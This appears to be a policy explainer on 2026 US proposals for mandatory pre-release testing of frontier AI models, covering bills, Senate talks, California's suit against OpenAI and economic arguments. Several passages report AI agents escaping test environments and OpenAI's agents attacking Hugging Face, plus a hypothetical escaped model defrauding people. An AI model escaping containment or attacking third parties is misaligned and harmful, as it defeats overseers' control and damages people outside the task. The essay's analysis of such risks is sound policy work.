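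Anthropic's bill differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in requiring the government to go to court before it suspends a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model immediately and defend the decision afterwards. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the stricter procedure, because it lost its two best models for more than two weeks in June on evidence it considered weak. A court can act within hours in an emergency, but it would have to decide a highly technical question on whatever evidence the government had by then. Anthropic's bill also doesn't require evaluators to be licensed, which is harder to justify because a developer could hire one that was inexperienced or too close to the company.

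### Why the Senate talks stalled

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

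A duty of care lets a developer choose its own safeguards. It suits a fast-changing technology because Congress does not have to specify each test, but a company may not learn that its precautions were inadequate until something has gone wrong. Much would depend on who tests the models before then, which the senators had not agreed on. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws.

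They may also have had different dangers in mind. Cruz wrote that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. In the summer's incidents, agents had escaped from test environments, and Democrats and safety groups wanted the law to cover such escapes too.

Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She posted her concerns on X on 9 September, in a dispute over how far the legislation should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

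On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluations before both internal and public deployment, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. The negotiators' draft did not meet the last condition because it overrode state laws.

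Some signatories have interests of their own. Alex Bores, one of the five individuals, sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which such a bill might override. FAR.AI tests models and could gain work from mandatory evaluations. But most of the other organisations have no comparable stake in a testing market, and the range of groups suggests that concern about the companies' promises extended well beyond AI safety specialists.

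By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had confirmed the committee would not act before the November elections. Cruz said he was frustrated, and that without an agreement any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. The companies signed the accord later that day, so it cannot have caused the breakdown, though it may have made the talks less urgent for Republicans who preferred self-regulation.

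Cantwell published her own principles on 7 October. According to a committee aide in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), government experts would examine risks such as biological and nuclear weapons, where secret knowledge matters, while outside groups might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Both would continue testing over time, and independent auditors would check compliance with standards written by NIST.

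Her framework would also cover open models, which the administration's August framework reportedly leaves out. Developers would have to report safety incidents, including unsafe cases of models improving themselves without human instruction. Her framework differs considerably from a bill she co-sponsored earlier in 2026, which would have had CAISI develop voluntary testing standards. The framework has no legislative text, and the aide said later discussions would determine the penalties.

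### After the November elections

Democrats are due to retake Congress in January, and Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Her position on government testing would then matter much more than it did in September. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to hold more hearings and issue more subpoenas over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Democrats could use the same powers to examine AI companies' safety practices, even if no bill passes.

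To pass a mandatory testing law, the new majority will need either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Some Republicans want rules. Maloy is co-leading the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Nathaniel Moran has urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let American companies move fast. Such safeguards could range from a disclosure rule to a testing law.

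The proposals had reached very different stages by early December:

- The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act has taken over its central provisions.
- Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte, who co-led the original, is not formally on the new version, though she says they are still talking. The revision has no binding federal safety standards.
- The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks have produced no published bill, and Cantwell's framework is still a set of principles.
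- The SAFE AI Act has a full discussion draft and one Republican sponsor.
- Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act.
- Anthropic has promised to revise the disputed part of its proposal.

Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That delays the bill somewhat but lets them combine ideas from competing versions.

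The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The override had been central to the bipartisan draft in June. Dropping it removes the safety groups' main complaint but could make a bill harder to pass, because Cruz and many companies wanted the override in exchange for federal rules.

### California sues OpenAI

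On 16 November, while Congress was debating how to prevent another break-in, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards and that the company had misled the public about safety. Officials had earlier decided that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

OpenAI's account of the warning signs its staff saw before the attack is likely to be important evidence. The New York Times has also reported that executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins, according to Basu. OpenAI could answer that the particular attack was hard to predict and that its leaders did not yet understand the signs.

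The case is still at an early stage. If California wins, other developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their agents, including during experiments that release reviews don't cover. But a more harmful attack might do damage that no payment could repair.

The bills in Congress would affect such lawsuits differently. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports but preserved generally applicable laws, so it would probably have allowed a case based on ordinary duties to the public. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could help a company in Hugging Face's position recover its losses without proving that the developer foresaw the attack.

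## The case for and against mandatory testing, set against the record

Supporters of mandatory testing argue that developers will test less than the public needs if testing is voluntary. Most opponents accept that the risks are real but doubt that a government review would reduce them enough to justify the delay, the cost and the power it would give officials.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

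The main economic argument for a mandate is that a developer bears only part of the harm it risks causing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the possible harms fall on third parties. The Hugging Face attack is an example, since OpenAI ran the test and another company had to clean up.

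Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a related result with a mathematical model of a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the price, and the firms can add safety training of their own. The supplier may spend too little, because bargaining leaves its customers with part of the value of a safer model. Tsoy considers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, and leaves out catastrophes. The shortfall in spending is probably larger for catastrophes, since most victims would have no contract with the supplier.

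The best reply is *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), which argues that companies know their own models better than any regulator and have commercial reasons to protect their reputations. Lawsuits add a further incentive by making companies pay for harm. Lyons's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested and kept off the market although no law required it to. That was a success for self-policing. But Lyons wrote in May, before OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and let their experiments continue, so the record now also includes a serious failure.

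### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing a model before release would avert a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. The developer would bear a tenth of the harm, and the delay would cost it $50 million. On average, the test would prevent $100 million of harm to society, but only $10 million of that would fall on the developer. The developer therefore skips the test, although society would be $50 million better off after subtracting the cost of the delay.

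More generally, let p be the chance of the accident, r the share of such accidents that the test would avert, H the harm, s the developer's share of the harm, R the business it would lose to competitors after an accident, and C the cost of the delay. Then:

- the developer tests voluntarily if r × p × (s × H + R) is greater than C;
- the test is worth doing for society if r × p × H is greater than C.

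R appears only in the developer's sum because its competitors gain the business it loses. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Benefit to society | Benefit to the developer | Cost of delay | Does the developer test voluntarily? | What a mandate would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $10 million | $50 million | No | Gains $50 million |
| The developer bears 60% of the harm | $100 million | $60 million | $50 million | Yes | Nothing extra |
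| An accident would also cost it $5 billion in business | $100 million | $60 million | $50 million | Yes | Nothing extra |
| Testing causes little delay | $100 million | $10 million | $5 million | Yes | Nothing extra |
| Testing causes a long delay | $100 million | $10 million | $150 million | No | Loses $50 million |
| The test averts only 40% of accidents | $40 million | $4 million | $50 million | No | Loses $10 million |

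With the original harm and a perfect test, a mandate is useful only if the delay costs between $10 million and $100 million. Below that range the company tests without a mandate, and above it the delay costs more than the test is worth.

False alarms narrow the range further. If the test wrongly held up one safe model in ten, at a cost of $300 million each time, the average cost per model would rise by about $30 million. Society would still gain $20 million from a test that averted every accident, but it would only break even on one that averted 80% of them.

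The 1% is the least certain number in any real calculation, because nobody has reliably estimated how often a frontier model would cause such an accident. At 0.1%, the test would be worth $10 million and the mandate would lose $40 million.

### Competition between developers

A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more broadly that private incentives favour speed and that markets undervalue checking what AI systems do.

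A rule that applies to everyone would reduce this penalty. Suppose $30 million of the $50 million delay cost in the example is business that moves to a competitor. The competitor gains that $30 million, so society loses only $20 million. If the competitor has to test its models too, the first company can expect to keep more of its customers.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos gives the argument some support. The company kept Mythos Preview off the market in April, but OpenAI soon had a model with similar hacking abilities, GPT-5.5, which was a public product by June. UK AISI counts the two models among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders only a short head start. Still, the company doesn't seem to have lost its position by waiting. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows its Claude Fable 5.2 with the highest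 score of any closed model on 3 December. Waiting might have been harder for a less successful developer.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, think companies have enough reason to accept a voluntary test of two or three weeks. One reason is the bad press a company would face if it bypassed federal testing and a wave of cyberattacks followed. They also argue that a voluntary system is the best way for companies to avoid a compulsory one. This incentive would weaken if Congress ever ruled out a mandate, so the voluntary system they favour depends partly on the threat of a mandate.

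Competition can also make companies more careful. In Tsoy's model, the competing customers generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Business customers could similarly push a developer to make its products safer, but mainly by reducing the errors that hurt those customers.

### Whether companies keep their promises

In *Check Before Launch*, published by the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that developers can withdraw from voluntary review at any time. Sexton argues that the United States would not accept this for cars, medicines or nuclear energy.

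Developers have cooperated unevenly. Meta had still not joined the testing agreements in June 2026, and leading developers' average transparency score fell in 2025, though the scoring also changed.

Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, replies that the major developers have generally not objected to government access and that most already take part. Castro sees collaboration as CAISI's strength and contrasts it with the European Union's compliance duties and penalties. British testing before release is also voluntary, and according to *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, developers cooperate because they find it useful. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* argues that the strongest case for testing before release is the flaws that CAISI found and companies later patched. However, a mandate is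 mainly meant for companies that are unwilling to take part voluntarily.

So far, the agreements' limited scope has caused more problems than companies withdrawing from them. A mandate that covered only releases would have the same gap and would have missed most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Rules that bind the government too

Some people who dislike licensing still want Congress to write the rules. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls pre-approval like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "deeply flawed" but argues that the current informal system may be worse. A formal regulator has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and companies can challenge those reasons. A statute sets out what officials may do. Under the informal system, Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its models back online.

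Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the federal government is going to block and restore access to frontier models. The left-leaning Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. A libertarian at the Cato Institute wants similar limits, which is an unusual agreement between the two.

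Opponents answer that a licensing law would give officials more power to abuse. Castro argues that once a company needs permission, technical decisions become political, and that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of Anthropic's products. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points to China, where an algorithm registry began as a light requirement after release, but regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its politics. Londoño adds that the FDA has ordered extra reviews of drugs for political reasons.

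The record since May weakens Castro's warning as an argument against legislation. Officials took Anthropic's two best models offline in June without any licensing law, so the lack of one did not protect the company. But a new law could make matters worse if it added a licensing power and left the old powers untouched, because officials could then choose whichever had fewer safeguards. To restrain the government, Congress would have to limit the use of export controls to take models offline, as well as publish the new standards.

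### Delay and the lead over China

Castro gives the fullest account of the concern about China that helped delay Trump's June order. Developers often release new models within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. If approval were required, American companies would have to wait for it, while foreign companies would not.

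How much delay the United States can accept depends on the size of its lead over China. The leading Chinese models are mostly open, so studies of open models give a good idea of that lead. Raschka measures how far behind an open model is by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

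Other estimates of the gap are larger:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026, and six to seven months for cyber ability in October, when the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.
- CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April.
- *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for questions that anyone can read, which may explain part of the difference.

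By the smallest of these estimates, a 30-day review of every new American model would cut the public lead from 93 days to 63, assuming Chinese developers were not delayed. The loss would not grow with each model, because companies can train the next one while officials review the last. A six-month review would put the best public American model behind the best Chinese one. The argument is therefore very strong against reviews as long as aircraft certification, but fairly weak against reviews of a few weeks.

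Delaying a model's release also does not slow the company's own use of it. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the lead that matters is in research or national defence, a review before public release would shorten it by less than the length of the delay.

### Models that anyone can download

Castro's other point about foreign developers is harder to answer. Restricting American companies would do little to stop determined attackers if they can download a comparable foreign model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. The nonprofit SaferAI gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could be used for harm, and it refused none of them.

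Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the model's successor, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Open models are also catching up on cyber tasks. UK AISI found the best one four to seven months behind this summer, compared with six to ten months in its earlier tests.

Better safeguards on an American model may therefore prevent a type of misuse for only a few months. If half the harm in the worked example would happen anyway through a downloaded foreign model, the test's value to society would fall from $100 million to $50 million, which equals the cost of the delay.

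Those months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing and of the review in Trump's order. Testing an American model also shows defenders what open models will probably be able to do next. Foreign models have no bearing on accidents inside American companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which would have happened whatever Z.ai had released.

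### Whether the tests are good enough to decide a release

Lyons doubts that anyone can certify a model as safe. A drug has fixed chemical properties and complex but measurable risks, whereas a language model has an almost unlimited range of inputs and uses, so testers do not know all the ways it might fail. Even developers with full access cannot eliminate hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Lyons concludes that a government certificate would give at most a "false sense of security".

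In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids part of this objection by asking for much less than a general certificate. He wants qualified third parties to test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Amodei accepts that a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers because nobody yet knew what form they would take, which is why Anthropic supported transparency laws first.

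Cyber tests are probably the closest to ready. Just Security describes the classified benchmark in Trump's order as "scaffolding" for a workable mandatory system, since it is meant to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, though outsiders can't check whether it does. Tests for loss of control are further behind, because an agent's behaviour depends so much on its set-up.

A test that finds a dangerous ability is much stronger evidence than a test that finds nothing. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during an evaluation, officials know it can do so, but if it doesn't break in, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. Government testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch, yet Amazon's researchers got around its safeguards within days. Immature tests can therefore justify holding back a model that fails them badly, but passing them does not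 prove that a model is safe.

### Staff, money and small companies

CAISI would need far more people to run a compulsory system. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year, a figure that the America First Policy Institute and the original draft of the Great American AI Act also proposed. The Institute for Security and Technology shows why staffing matters in its analysis of a plan for compulsory CAISI evaluations. The plan would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so understaffing would greatly weaken the requirement. Without such a deadline, understaffing would delay the release of safe models.

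This is a serious objection to starting a mandate now, but a weak one to ever having it, because there are only about five frontier developers and even $100 million a year is small compared with what they spend. Castro, who opposes pre-approval, also wants Congress to increase CAISI's funding, so the two sides agree on that first step.

Lyons argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb compliance costs that would keep a startup out of the market, and that licensing would push products towards the same design. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, a request Lyons considers sincere but unsurprising from a market leader. When Amodei published his proposal in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

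A delay that costs $50 million takes 0.5% of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, and 50% from one that earns $100 million. Thresholds can exempt most small companies, and public money could pay for the tests. Neither fully helps a new company with its first frontier model, because that model may be as dangerous as a large competitor's. Similarly, in Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment in safety, but strict ones can slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

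### The free speech question

The First Amendment generally forbids prior restraint, the requirement that people get the government's permission before they express something. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends chatbot output as speech and compares it with the offensive and disturbing expression that the Supreme Court has protected. "We protect speech precisely because it is powerful," the think tank writes. Castro also likens models to publications and points out that even the narrow system for reviewing books by former national security officials has led to years of disputes.

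Some people who want to restrict dangerous AI support part of this argument. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think the amendment probably also protects the text a language model generates, because that text is the product of a tool people use. They would class limits on open release, or on access through a developer's programming interface, as an administrative prior restraint.

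The best answer to the free-speech objection is that testing whether a model can write working attack code concerns what the code does, not what opinion it expresses. Courts may accept that distinction for cyberattacks and pathogens. A review that also considered political bias or misinformation would be much harder to defend. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. That danger exists under any system that lets the government delay a model's release, including the present informal one.

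The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns that laws requiring companies to publish information about their systems can also face First Amendment challenges. Still, requiring companies to give officials test results in confidence restricts much less speech than banning a release. A law that allows a ban would be easier to defend if it named a few specific dangers, set a short deadline and gave the company quick access to a judge.

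### Products that keep changing

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, thinks the government should regulate developers instead of individual models. In a June essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, according to SmarterX, he proposed that government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework. This suits products that companies update constantly, because auditors examine how a company makes changes and do not have to start again after each one.

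Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology raises a related objection, which the advocacy group Encode reproduces. She argues that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would do nothing about those risks, she says, and would lengthen the time in which only the company can study its most advanced model. The Hugging Face attack, a few weeks after Trump's order, fits her point about internal use very well.

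Sexton replies that a mandate need not be a single approval. He wants evaluations to run throughout development and after release, and any decision to block a model to be temporary and reversible. In principle, this meets most of the objection, but it makes the staffing problem worse because officials would have to follow every important model for years. Some bills in Congress would require tests before internal use, which addresses Toner's objection more directly.

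### What drugs and aircraft can teach

Supporters and opponents both compare AI with medicines. The comparison is useful because a drug company must give outsiders evidence to examine and cannot decide for itself that its product is safe enough to sell. Amodei reports that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system, partly because regulators assume that many candidates will fail or have serious safety problems. Sexton, who supports vetting for AI, cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

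The comparison with drug approval fails mainly because AI models change much faster than drugs. A seven-year review would outlast many generations of models. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, while a developer can change a model's filters overnight and a customer can connect it to new tools. Another difference favours stricter rules for AI. A drug mainly endangers the patient, who can weigh the risk against the benefit, but an AI-assisted cyberattack or pathogen may harm people who never used the model.

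Aircraft are closer in that respect, and Amodei prefers them as a precedent. He wants officials to be able to block a frontier model, or reverse its release, if it does not meet high safety standards. Either a government agency like the FAA or authorised private organisations would do the tests. But engineers know a good deal about the conditions in which an aircraft will fly, whereas nobody can list the jobs that customers will give an AI agent. The same model may run both a harmless coding assistant and an agent attacking a network. Castro's figure of five to nine years is a good reason not to copy the FAA's timetable, but a weaker argument against independent inspection, which need not take that long.

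### Liability, disclosure, audits and monitoring

If the main problem is that developers bear too little of the harm, Congress could make them bear more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes requiring companies that deploy highly autonomous commercial agents to carry insurance or hold capital in proportion to their scale and potential harm. In the worked example, a developer that had to pay for more than half the harm would test voluntarily. Officials would not have to choose the test, and the company could look for a cheaper way to reduce the same risk.

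Insurers might then demand safety measures. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that this can cover only harms for which developers are legally liable. A victim has to trace the harm to the model, which may be impossible after a biological attack, and no company can pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Insurers also need data on rare disasters to set prices, and there is still little public data on incidents.

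*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would partly reverse this approach. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that volunteered, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that companies would remain liable for loss of control and for their own use of a model. Ball's example is an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers online. A similar incident occurred more than a year later. For misuse, developers would be liable for less of the harm, so the public would depend heavily on the quality of the certification.

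Compulsory disclosure costs less than mandatory testing and need not delay a release. It also gives lawmakers evidence for later rules, which was Amodei's reason for supporting it. *AI Regulation* notes that a law may require information nobody can collect, and that an agency needs technical skill to check what it receives. California's law had another problem, because its definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Disclosure also prevents harm only if someone who reads the report can act on it.

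Independent audits can cover more than a published report does, including internal use, security and how staff respond to warnings, where OpenAI's worst failures occurred. Sexton worries that auditors paid by developers could become "rubber stamps" and that private firms would find it harder to use classified information.

Monitoring after release can catch failures that no tester thought of, but it cannot recall a downloaded model or a released pathogen. The case for testing before release is strongest for irreversible dangers like these.

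Congress could regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical advice, instead of the models themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds serious objections to both approaches. Rules on use give developers more freedom to experiment, but they can be much more onerous overall because they apply to many other businesses. They would also do little about a developer that loses control of its own agents.

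### Disagreements of fact and of value

Much of this dispute concerns facts that better evidence could settle. Castro and Sexton disagree about whether a mandatory review would slow American companies more than the current uncertainty does. Lyons and Amodei disagree about how much a test can reveal. Researchers could measure how often evaluations predict later failures, how long they take and how quickly foreign models catch up. Good answers might lead people who now disagree to put similar numbers into the worked example.

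People could still reach different conclusions about mandatory testing. A 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in harm has the same average cost as a 10% chance of $10 billion, but many people would pay more to avoid the first because a country might not recover from it. Others give more weight to the certain harm from slower progress, including delayed medical treatments. People also differ over whether they trust the government or the companies less with a powerful technology.

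Ball accepts the risks but does not support a mandate. In an interview with Wiblin, he said some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive within 20 years, and he called the use of AI in bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously". Yet he thinks a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to what the public wants after people have seen a problem. Amodei replies in effect that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may need to pass a law. Ball's principle is a value judgement, but it is much easier to accept if the first disaster is small enough to learn from.
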